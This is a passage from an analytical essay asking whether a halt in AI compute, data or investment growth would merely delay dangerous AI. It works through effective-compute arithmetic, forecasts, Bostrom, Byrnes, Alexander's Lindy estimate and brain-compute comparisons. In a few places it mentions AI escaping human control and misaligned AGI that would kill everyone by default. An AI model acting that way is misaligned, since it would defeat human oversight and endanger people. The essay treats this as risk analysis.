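# Would a stall in AI scaling only postpone catastrophic risk?

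## What drives AI progress and what a stall would stop

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since about 2010, mostly because developers have trained them with far more computing power, more data and better methods. A *scaling stall* is a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in the growth of the computing power, data or money that goes into frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI make the *postponement argument* that a stall would delay dangerous AI but not prevent it, because researchers would keep finding better methods and chips would keep getting cheaper.

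*Dangerous AI* here means AI that could cause a global catastrophe, either through misuse or because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Fears include AI making it easier to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, and AI systems escaping human control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on each in the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. People disagree about how capable a system must be to count as dangerous.

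### Compute, data and algorithms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model does well on its examples. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. Developers pay for more compute because each tenfold increase tends to improve performance by a predictable amount. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. It has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but it is not guaranteed to hold beyond the range they have tried.

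*Experimental compute* is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the final run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, machine-generated training data and models that the companies never released. These estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending, not arithmetic performed. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments' share of the arithmetic is probably lower than their share of spending.

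Data are the text, images and other material a model learns from. *AI in 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that training sets for language models have grown about 2.7-fold a year.

*Algorithmic progress* covers improvements in method that let the same compute produce a more capable model, or let less compute produce an equally capable one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new training method A′ over an old method A as a function f(C) such that A′, using compute C/f(C), matches what A achieves with C. If f(C) is 3, the new method needs a third of the compute. If f stays near 1 for small runs and rises for large ones, the new method is a *compute-dependent improvement*, and developers who cannot afford large runs gain little from it.

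*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Because the releases were only a month apart, the comparison is better evidence of a gap in efficiency between the two firms than of a yearly rate of progress.

The last driver is *price-performance*, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, which has been growing by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 a year.

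### Effective compute

These quantities combine into one formula:

effective compute = money spent × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the number of dollars spent multiplied by the number of operations per dollar. Multiplying it by algorithmic efficiency, which is set to 1 in a chosen base year, gives effective compute, the amount of compute that base-year methods would have needed for the same result. For example, a developer that spends $100 million at 10^18 operations per dollar gets 10^26 FLOP of training compute. If methods have become three times as efficient since the base year, effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

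Because the factors multiply, their growth rates do too. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) starts from training compute growing 5× a year and price-performance growing 1.4×, and infers that spending is growing 5 / 1.4 = 3.57×. Epoch's separate estimate for the growth of training costs is close, at 3.5×. Algorithmic efficiency also grows about 3× a year, so effective compute grows about 15× a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, a little under half of that growth comes from higher spending, about two-fifths from better algorithms and an eighth from cheaper computing. A developer on a fixed budget would still see effective compute grow roughly 4× a year if the other two factors kept their pace.

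The algorithmic figure is the least certain of the three. Bengio and colleagues report that studies of language models point to about 3× a year but cannot rule out anything from 2× to 6×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen. Once the effect of cheaper hardware is removed, these estimates give about 3× a year for models whose weights anyone can download. The agreement between the two methods somewhat supports the figure for past years, but compute was also growing very fast then, so neither method gives the rate that would hold in a stall.

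### How fast compute is growing

The training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard dated 5 November. It has doubled every 5.2 months and increased about 10,000-fold over the period. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5× a year. That rate was about 6× in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant and thinks a lull between chip generations may explain it.

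Each year's additions of new chips are still 2.5 times the size of the previous year's, so the drop from 6× to 2.5× is not a stall.

Frontier training compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only while the leading developers take a growing share of that supply. Their share has had room to grow. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five best-equipped developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. If those two quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, frontier compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's stock of chips. Continuing to quadruple it every year would require more than doubling capital spending annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.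 Growth in frontier compute could therefore slow markedly within a few years, even without a crash or ban.

### Four events that go by the name of a stall

In the mildest case, compute stops growing and the existing stock stays in use. Spending times price-performance is then flat across the industry, but algorithmic efficiency can still rise. The largest training run could also get bigger for a while. Epoch's *AI in 2030* put a single frontier run at about 2.5% of installed capacity, so a developer could train on a larger share of the chips.

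A shrinking stock of chips would be more severe. It would happen if chips wore out, or if governments seized or dismantled them, faster than factories made new ones. The product of the same two factors would then fall below its present level, affecting experiments as well as final training runs.

New training data could also run out. Each further operation would then achieve less, which the formula includes as lower algorithmic efficiency, while money and price-performance would be unaffected. Epoch estimates the stock of public human-written text at 10^14 to 10^15 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and thinks frontier training could use it up before 2030, plausibly before 2027. It does not expect that to halt scaling. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, and models can generate training data themselves. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese developer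 DeepSeek needed an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems, from which the model produced trillions of tokens. This approach suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but it is uncertain how well it works in other fields. It also uses a lot of compute, so a data shortage would be harder to overcome if compute had stopped growing too.

The fourth event is a fall in investment, which lowers the money term. Epoch expects that in a downturn companies would cut back on training and concentrate on selling access to models with roughly existing capabilities. Spending may already be growing too fast. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) compares the actual growth in training compute with the growth that would maximise a developer's profit, and under most of its assumptions about demand, actual growth is too fast. But less money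 would not immediately mean less compute. Even with flat spending on chips, the world's stock would keep growing for years, as You points out, and each dollar would continue to buy more compute.

The table below shows how one year of each event would change effective compute at the rates above. For the two events that involve a fall, it uses a halving as an example. The figures are multiples of the year before, and in the investment row they refer to the compute that the year's money buys.

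| Event | Money × price-performance | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 3.57 × 1.4 = 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Compute stops growing | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Stock of compute halves | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| New data run out | 5 | below 3 | below 15 |
| Investment halves | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 |

Effective compute rises even in years when compute or money halves, entirely because of the assumed 3× a year of algorithmic progress in the third column. If algorithmic progress slowed to 1.5× a year once compute stopped growing, the second row would be 1.5, and halving the compute stock would cancel a full year of algorithmic progress.

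None of the four events would directly stop research, because the researchers, their published results and the models they have already trained would remain. New ideas also take effect quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that developers can use a better training algorithm in their next run, whereas a chip factory takes three to five years to build. The indirect effects could still be large, because a deep enough fall in investment would reduce both the chips available for experiments and the money for researchers' salaries. Epoch sees some evidence that discovering new algorithms depends on growing compute, and calls this a key uncertainty in its forecast.

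### What forecasters expect

Epoch's *AI in 2030* projects that present trends will continue to the end of the decade, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of writing. Epoch names three kinds of change as the most credible reasons for a departure from trend: a shift in how society directs AI development, such as a turn in investor sentiment or tight regulation; a shortage of chips or energy; and the automation of AI research itself, which would speed up progress. It does not include running out of data among them. Epoch finds no technical obstacle, among those it considers, that clearly blocks scaling before 2030, and it treats investment as the largest uncertainty.

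The *International AI Safety Report* includes a "Progress stalls" scenario, in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025. Systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they make things up, lose track during long jobs and need a good deal of human checking. Bengio and colleagues say such a stall could result from diminishing returns from larger training runs, limits on access to compute or other inputs, a significant drop in investment, or a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs. They compare it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots.

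The scenario comes from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, where Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed it in more detail in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They express the plateau partly as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In their scenario, the best systems of 2030 succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about four hours. They reached that figure by doubling the horizon of the systems then available. Their evidence stops in October 2025, so a stall that began at the end of 2026 would freeze AI at a higher level. They call the scenario plausible but attach no probability to it. In "Slow Burn", the mildest of the five futures in the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, progress slows but does not stop.

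"Progress stalls" means that AI capabilities stop improving, which is a stronger condition than a scaling stall. Compute, data and money could all stop growing while better methods kept raising capability. For capabilities to plateau, important new ideas would have to stop coming too. Hobbs and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt their own scenario, because past trends lead them to think that some algorithmic innovations that advance AI capabilities are likely before 2030.

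## The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the postponement argument needs five premises:

1. Finite resources are enough to build dangerous AI.
2. Research on algorithms continues through a stall.
3. Computing hardware keeps getting cheaper.
4. The incentive to build persists.
5. Nothing else stops development for good.

The conclusion is that dangerous AI arrives later, not never.

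The usual support for premise 1 is the human brain, a finite physical object that can reason and plan. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, argues that computer chips will eventually run brain-like algorithms as capable as any human and a hundred times faster, in enormous numbers. The brain shows that such intelligence is physically possible, but not that engineers can work out how to build it in any given time.

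Under premises 2 and 3, two of the three factors in effective compute keep growing: algorithmic efficiency and price-performance. The third, spending, need not grow, but somebody has to keep spending, so the argument needs premise 4. The incentive is to build a useful system that also happens to be dangerous, since hardly anyone wants a dangerous system for its own sake.

Premise 5 has to exclude everything else that could end development, from a worldwide ban to a war that destroys the chip industry. It is hard to establish because nobody can list in advance what might happen over several decades.

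### Three versions of the conclusion

The probability of an AI catastrophe is the chance that dangerous AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. The five premises concern only its arrival. How much they imply about the overall risk depends on which of three conclusions someone draws from them.

The strong version of the argument is that a stall leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged. This requires a further premise, that the date advanced AI arrives makes no difference to how well things go. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt that premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and both apply even if every possible technology will eventually be invented. The order of invention matters, because protective technologies might come before the destructive ones they guard against. Society might also become better at handling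 dangerous inventions, in which case delaying the riskiest ones would help.

On the moderate version, a stall lowers the probability of catastrophe only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a stall dangerous AI is certain to arrive and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a stall makes arrival 90% likely, and better preparation during the extra time reduces the chance of catastrophe after arrival to 15%, the overall risk falls from 20% to 13.5%. Most of that reduction comes from the better preparation. A reduction of this size would refute the strong version. Whether it would also refute the moderate version depends on whether a cut of about a third counts as small.

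The weak version is that a stall alone is no reason to stop worrying. It requires only that the five premises together are likely enough to leave a serious risk, and a 13.5% risk of catastrophe would plainly be serious. It also fits the advice in Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) to spread one's expectations about transformative AI over several decades and prepare for late arrival as well as early.

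### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) proposed a much more general form of the argument in *The Future of Humanity*, a decade before his paper on vulnerability. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines which corner fills first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. A neglected technology eventually arrives by some indirect route, or because general advances have made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For AI, cheaper chips could be one such advance.

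The proviso that efforts do not cease is easy to satisfy in a scaling stall, since universities, chip designers and software companies could carry on. It would fail only if nearly all inventive activity stopped worldwide. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom calls such a general halt "exceedingly unpromising" and says it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more favourable to giving up particular lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium.

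Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could still be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that even endless effort would never reach it, which would undermine the inference from premises 1–3 to the arrival of dangerous AI. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. In that case premise 4 or 5 would have failed, for example because societies never built a technology they have so far declined to build. Bostrom also notes that people may obtain a capability without using it.

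Bostrom offers the conjecture as a plausible idea, and allows that someone might accept its thrust without thinking it strictly true. Its larger weakness here is that it gives no dates. In a shorter essay with the same title, he asks doubters whether their scepticism is about "ultimate feasibility or merely about timescales", and whether they would still hold to it over fifty years, two hundred or ten thousand. That is a fair challenge to someone who says a technology will never arrive. But a delay of ten thousand years would be as good as prevention for anyone deciding what to do about AI this century.

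### If language models are not enough

Most recent statements of the argument reply to a narrower kind of sceptic, who thinks large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, cannot become dangerous in the way people fear. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, asserts that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* drew on an apparent industry view in 2024 that bigger training runs had diminishing returns. Its picture of progress is out of date, but people still commonly doubt catastrophe because they think scaling has a limit.

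Byrnes shares the scepticism about LLMs, but he expects some other kind of AI to transform the world and sees no reason why a limit on LLMs would make that AI go well for humanity. He would be slightly less worried if he thought LLMs could transform the world. One of his examples is Sarah Constantin's post "Why I am not an AI doomer", which he thinks should have had a different title. Constantin agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that making it value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She disputes only that this will happen soon through bigger LLMs.

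Byrnes is much less sure about timing. In 2023, he was fairly confident that transformative AI would not come that year, and probably not in 2024, but he was increasingly unsure about later years. The field had changed beyond recognition in the previous 10 or 20 years, so he thought another 10 or 20 would be more than enough to invent a new technique, refine it and scale it up. His answer to whether that will happen is "Maybe, maybe not. Nobody knows." This is the weak version of the postponement argument. He rejects the strong version because he sees slow but steady progress in preparing for dangerous AI and would much rather it came later.

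In June 2026 he added a note regretting the word "plateau" in his title. Chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since Stockfish 18 easily beats Stockfish 17, which easily beats Stockfish 16, but they are not going to take over the world. He now thinks he should have said that LLMs may keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others, and that the abilities they lack are the ones that matter. On this view, LLMs could keep scoring better on benchmarks without ever becoming transformative, and a later system that has the missing abilities could still become dangerous.

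*Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument but emphasizes how often researchers get around obstacles. Critics used to object that LLMs think in a single pass and cannot sustain long chains of reasoning, but LLMs now produce such chains and review them. That is a good reason not to treat today's limits as permanent, but it is weaker evidence about progress during a stall, because researchers overcame that obstacle while the industry was growing extremely fast.

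The same caution applies to Byrnes. If LLMs reach their limit while the industry is rich, researchers still have plenty of chips and money to try something else, whereas a scaling stall may leave them with less of both. Byrnes answers that algorithms are the real bottleneck and that the right ones might need no more compute than GPT-4 did, since he thinks a single good graphics chip already performs more operations per second than a brain. He even guesses that restricting scale would speed up work on algorithms. If he is right, a stall in compute would delay dangerous AI very little.

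### Alexander's estimate from Lindy's law

Byrnes gives no probabilities, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, does in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long the wait would be.

His list of landmarks runs from neural networks in the 1950s through the multi-layer perceptron (1967) and modern deep learning (2010) to the transformer, the network design behind LLMs (2017). Critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say the field went wrong with LLMs, so he assumes the missing advance is as large as the transformer. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will on average last about as long in the future as it has lasted so far. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the median wait for an equal advance is nine more years.

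The rule also gives the rest of the distribution. If t years have passed, the probability of waiting at least Y × t more is

P(further wait ≥ Y × t) = 1 / (1 + Y)

If the chance that the advance comes sooner is 25%, this probability is 75%, which makes Y one third. A third of nine years is three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the same calculation gives a little over five years. Alexander concludes that someone who insists a new paradigm is needed should still give a 25% chance that it arrives within three to five years, which is about when people who think LLMs are sufficient expect AGI.

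He leaves out the upper end of the distribution. The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer takes more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. So the calculation supports the weak version of the postponement argument, but it also implies a substantial chance of a very long delay. It also estimates only the time until a new paradigm is discovered, and AGI might require more than one further advance of that size.

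### Does the rule deserve trust?

Alexander himself reserves Lindy's law for "conditions of true ignorance". In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published the same month, he says the best way to predict a trend is to understand the process behind it.

The rule has a respectable basis. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) considers an event that has the same unknown chance of happening every year, with every value up to some maximum seeming equally likely. Each year without the event is evidence that the yearly chance is low, so the expected wait grows. In the long run, the median remaining wait equals the time already elapsed, as in Alexander's calculation. This is a reasonable model of waiting for a scientific breakthrough we know very little about.

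The physicist Carlton Caves criticises the formula more harshly in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had popularised it, reasoning that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's lifetime. Caves shows that this works only while the thing's age is unknown. Once you know the age, your prediction depends entirely on what you already believed about how long such things last, and Gott's formula is right only if you can identify no relevant timescale. To illustrate this, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that it would die before reaching twice its age. The formula gave each dog an even chance of living that long. Gott declined, and Caves would have won every bet because all six dogs died before then.

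AI research has many identifiable timescales, set by factors such as how long experiments take, how many researchers are working and how fast their computing power grows. A stall would change several of these, so the nine years since the transformer, when compute grew enormously, are a doubtful guide to the next nine without that growth. Alexander considers whether new ideas get harder to find. He replies that growing numbers of researchers have usually made up for this and that AI systems will soon add to them, so he regards the Lindy estimate as an upper bound. A stall that began with a collapse in funding would weaken that reply.

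Gott tested his formula on 44 plays running in New York in 1993, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% intervals. But those intervals are wide. They put the time something has left at between one thirty-ninth of its present age and 39 times that age. For the transformer, that means a wait of between twelve weeks and 351 years for a successor.

Alexander's dates allow another check. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a 25% chance of an equal advance by 1979 and even odds by 1985. In 2009, a year before deep learning arrived, it would have put the median at 2051 and the chance of success within a year at about 2%. Someone who used the rule every year from 1967 to 2010 would have guessed too early a date in the first half of the period and too late a date in the second. Ord shows that this pattern holds for any lifespan, so the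 rule's guesses are too early as often as they are too late, even when they are very inaccurate.

The result also depends heavily on the starting landmark. The 25% point is eight months away if the missing advance is only as big as the reasoning methods of 2024, which are also on Alexander's list, but about twenty years away if it is as big as the multi-layer perceptron and nothing since then counts. I take the three-year figure as a reason not to rule out an early breakthrough, and give it little weight beyond that.

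Alexander's second argument does not use Lindy's law. If LLMs stop improving with scale, he expects a few months of confusion while the frontier companies try out proposals they already have, after which "scaling will continue from wherever it left off". The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale it up, and they have now built the data centres. This is plausible if the chips stay in use and their owners stay solvent during the stall. For other cases, his essay on sigmoids contains a counterexample. Successive kinds of engine raised the air speed record to about 3,500 km/h, and then nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop the next kind.

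### How much progress is enough

Premises 2 and 3 require only that algorithms and chips keep improving. This doesn't guarantee the conclusion, because the improvements must also add up to enough to create catastrophic risk.

Call the ratio between the effective compute that dangerous AI needs and the effective compute available today the gap. If effective compute grows by a factor m₁ in the first year, m₂ in the second and so on, dangerous AI arrives by year n only if

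m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ ≥ gap

or, in logarithms, if the yearly gains sum to at least the logarithm of the gap. Nobody knows how large the gap is. A gap of 1,000×, or three orders of magnitude, makes the arithmetic easy.

Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5×, a little above the central estimate of 3×. Effective compute then grows 17.5× a year, or 1.24 orders of magnitude, and the gap of three orders of magnitude closes in 3 / 1.24 = 2.4 years. If a stall holds spending flat, cheaper hardware still adds 1.4× a year, and algorithmic progress slows to 1.37×. Effective compute then grows 1.92× a year, or 0.283 orders of magnitude, and the gap closes in 10.6 years, about eight years later than without the stall.

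Both cases assume that the yearly gain stays constant. If the logarithm of that gain instead halves every year, effective compute grows 1.92× in the first year, 1.38× in the second and 1.18× in the third. Progress continues indefinitely, but total growth never exceeds 1.92² = 3.7×, and the gap never closes. The table adds two slower declines.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Most it can ever reach | Time to close a 1,000× gap |
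|---|---|---|
| 17.5×, constant | no limit | 2.4 years |
| 1.92×, constant | no limit | 10.6 years |
| 1.92× at first, gain shrinks 5% a year | about 450,000× | about 15 years |
| 1.92× at first, gain shrinks 10% a year | about 670× | never |
| 1.92× at first, gain halves every year | about 3.7× | never |

Gains must shrink by more than about 9.4% a year for a stall to prevent dangerous AI rather than postpone it. A few years of real data could hardly distinguish a rate just above this threshold from one just below it, so an observer early in a stall might not be able to tell which outcome to expect. The size of the gap matters just as much. If it were only 3×, even gains that halved every year would close it in under three years.

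Under other patterns, the conclusion is true but hardly matters. If the yearly gain fell to half its initial size in the second year, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the total would grow without limit and dangerous AI would eventually arrive, but closing the 1,000× gap would take about 23,000 years.

Measuring the gap in effective compute also requires assuming that more computing power can make up for worse methods. Byrnes thinks it can't, because no amount of compute would give LLMs the abilities they lack. If he is right, the gap would be infinite for LLMs, but it might turn out to be small or already closed once someone found the right method.

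## Whether dangerous AI could be built without much more compute

Few people dispute premise 1 of the postponement argument, that finite resources are enough to build dangerous AI. But a stall in compute would leave developers with roughly the chips they have now, so the argument holds only if today's hardware, or not much more, is enough for anyone with the right algorithm.

People who think dangerous AI could be built without much more compute usually point to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700. Byrnes thinks the brain performs fewer operations per second than one good graphics chip (GPU). In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he also guesses that one GPU probably has as much memory as a brain, and that 1,000 almost certainly have more. In January 2023 he gave 75% odds that a gaming PC with one high-end GPU could run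 an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, assuming people already knew the algorithm and had spent a few years making it efficient.

### How much the brain computes

Nobody can count the brain's operations directly, because neurons do not do arithmetic the way a chip does. A common estimate multiplies three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

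A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Suppose each synapse passes on between 0.1 and 1 signal a second, and a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal. The total is then between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15, in the middle of that range. The number of operations per signal is the weakest part of the calculation, because anyone who thinks the chemistry inside each neuron matters for thought will put it much higher.

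Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. The estimates cited here span eight orders of magnitude, from 10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s. An H100 could run a hundred brains if the lowest is right, but a single brain would need a million H100s if the highest is right.

Physics gives a rough check on the high figures. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Even if each operation erased only one bit, a brain performing 10^21 operations a second would be working within a factor of seven of that limit, which is hard to believe of living tissue. A computer that imitated neurons in fine detail might still need that many operations, but it would copy a great deal that thinking may not require.

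Language models offer evidence, independent of biology, about how much computation skilled work needs. Running one takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a model that uses a trillion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second performs 10^14 operations a second. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but no plausible size would bring the total near the 10^20 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to the brain. Skilled programming and mathematics, at least, need far less computation than that, though the abilities that language models still lack might need more.

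### Learning, evolution and discovery

All these figures are for running a mind that already exists, but an adult brain has also been through years of learning. *On AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a measure that includes those years, the compute needed to run a human brain for 18 years (about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds). The table compares it with the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that xAI used to train Grok 4.

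| Brain's operations per second | 18 years of operation, in FLOP | Grok 4's training compute, in 18-year lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.7 × 10^21 | about 88,000 |
| 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | about 880 |
| 10^17 | 5.7 × 10^25 | about 9 |
| 10^21 | 5.7 × 10^29 | about 0.001 |

By the middle estimates of the brain's compute, developers passed the yardstick some time ago. But Grok 4 could not do everything an 18-year-old can, such as learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Either those estimates are too low or the training method used compute much less efficiently than a brain does. Byrnes would favour the second explanation, which would mean that hardware is no longer the obstacle. However, that much compute should produce human-level results only with algorithms as good as the brain's, and nobody has such algorithms.

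Counting only a lifetime of learning also leaves out evolution. Children's genes build brains that are ready to learn certain things quickly, so children do not start from random connections. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes (three billion letters at two bits each), and only part of that concerns the brain, but evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to find it. Engineers can search far more cleverly than evolution did, so they should need far fewer trials. How many they need is unknown, and the brain's efficiency does not help us estimate the number.

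OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm, shows that a project with plenty of compute can still lack much of what it needs. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped every connection between them. Project leaders expected success by 2014, or 2020 at the latest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reported in 2023 that after a decade of work the simulated worms could neither crawl nor eat.

### Could it fit on a single machine?

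Daly (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez launched the bill in March 2026. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, commenters disagreed about how much such a ban could achieve. One said it would slow the race to AGI but not end it, because better algorithms would eventually let a single machine do training that now takes a data centre, in only slightly more time. Another, Adam Scholl, a researcher at Missing Measures, thinks it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, on a laptop. He still wants to restrict data centres to gain time.

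By another commenter's rough estimate, a powerful laptop of the future might perform 10^15 operations a second, a big training cluster today 10^20 and a future cluster 10^23. The commenter argued that anyone confident that a data centre could produce dangerous AI should mostly expect that a laptop could too, unless they have a detailed reason to put the threshold between the two. That conclusion is too hasty, because a training run that takes today's cluster 100 days would take the laptop about 27,000 years. Training methods would have to become 100,000 times more efficient to bring that back to 100 days, which would take about ten years at 3× a year, or 37 years at 1.37× a year, the slower rate used in the earlier example of a stall.

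Those calculations also assume that every gain carries over to small machines, but some may not. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classes some advances as compute-dependent, and these can even hurt performance in small runs.

A model that fits in a machine's memory can still take too long to train on it. Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues on training models of more than 100 billion parameters on one GPU. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model of 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 38 years on a chip running at a steady 10^15 FLOP per second.

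The better reply to Scholl's side is about how hard superintelligence would be to discover. One commenter wrote that people who already had the recipe and could study it safely for ten years would find a way to carry it out in a single data centre, but that discovering it there would be much harder. This commenter thinks language models lack some part of intelligence, that only larger models have made up for this, and that researchers who cannot keep building and studying larger ones would be "throwing darts with the lights off". Someone else objected that evolution had done much of the brain's learning in advance, so a laptop starting from random numbers would face a far harder task than a child does. A third critic was about 85% confident that ending industrial-scale investment would be enough to keep superintelligence off consumer machines, because independent researchers would not work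 out how to build it any time soon.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, takes nearly the opposite view of discovery. He expects a new kind of AI that needs "frighteningly little training compute", and he guesses that getting from a version that seems irrelevant to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He acknowledges that this belief is unusual. If he is right, a small group could do the decisive work without a large cluster. But his estimate starts only once the early version exists, so it doesn't predict when the breakthrough will come.

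Most kinds of stall would stop compute from growing but leave the big clusters in place, and ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* points out that existing data centres could run ever stronger models as algorithms improve. The question about laptops therefore matters mainly if governments dismantle the clusters or chips wear out and aren't replaced. The difficulty of discovering better algorithms matters in every case, because a fixed stock of chips also limits how many ideas researchers can try and at what scale.

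### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives reasons to think that progress gets harder as it goes on. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the idea that self-improving AI will soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

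Good ideas become harder to find. New drug approvals in the United States fell from over 40 per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, since research effort became 18 times less productive. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same problem even if they are AIs, because the difficulty lies in the subject.

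Bottlenecks can hold back a process even when most of it speeds up. If engineers can accelerate nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times faster. Physical constraints such as energy and the size of atoms also slow chip improvement.

His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in compute produced only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, the gains look linear because the survey measured play by Elo rating. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Linear gains in rating were also enough to take chess programs past the world champion.

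Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion, which premise 1 does not require. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and accepts that diminishing returns may do little harm to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. His case is therefore strong evidence against the postponement argument if dangerous AI is many orders of magnitude beyond today's systems, but much weaker if it is close. A stall would strengthen his case, because the chip industry overcame falling productivity by spending more, and a stall would prevent that kind of increase.

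### The 2043 paper

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. They define *transformative AGI* as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, with the limit set at $25 an hour. They list ten conditions for reaching it by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Probability |
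|---|---|
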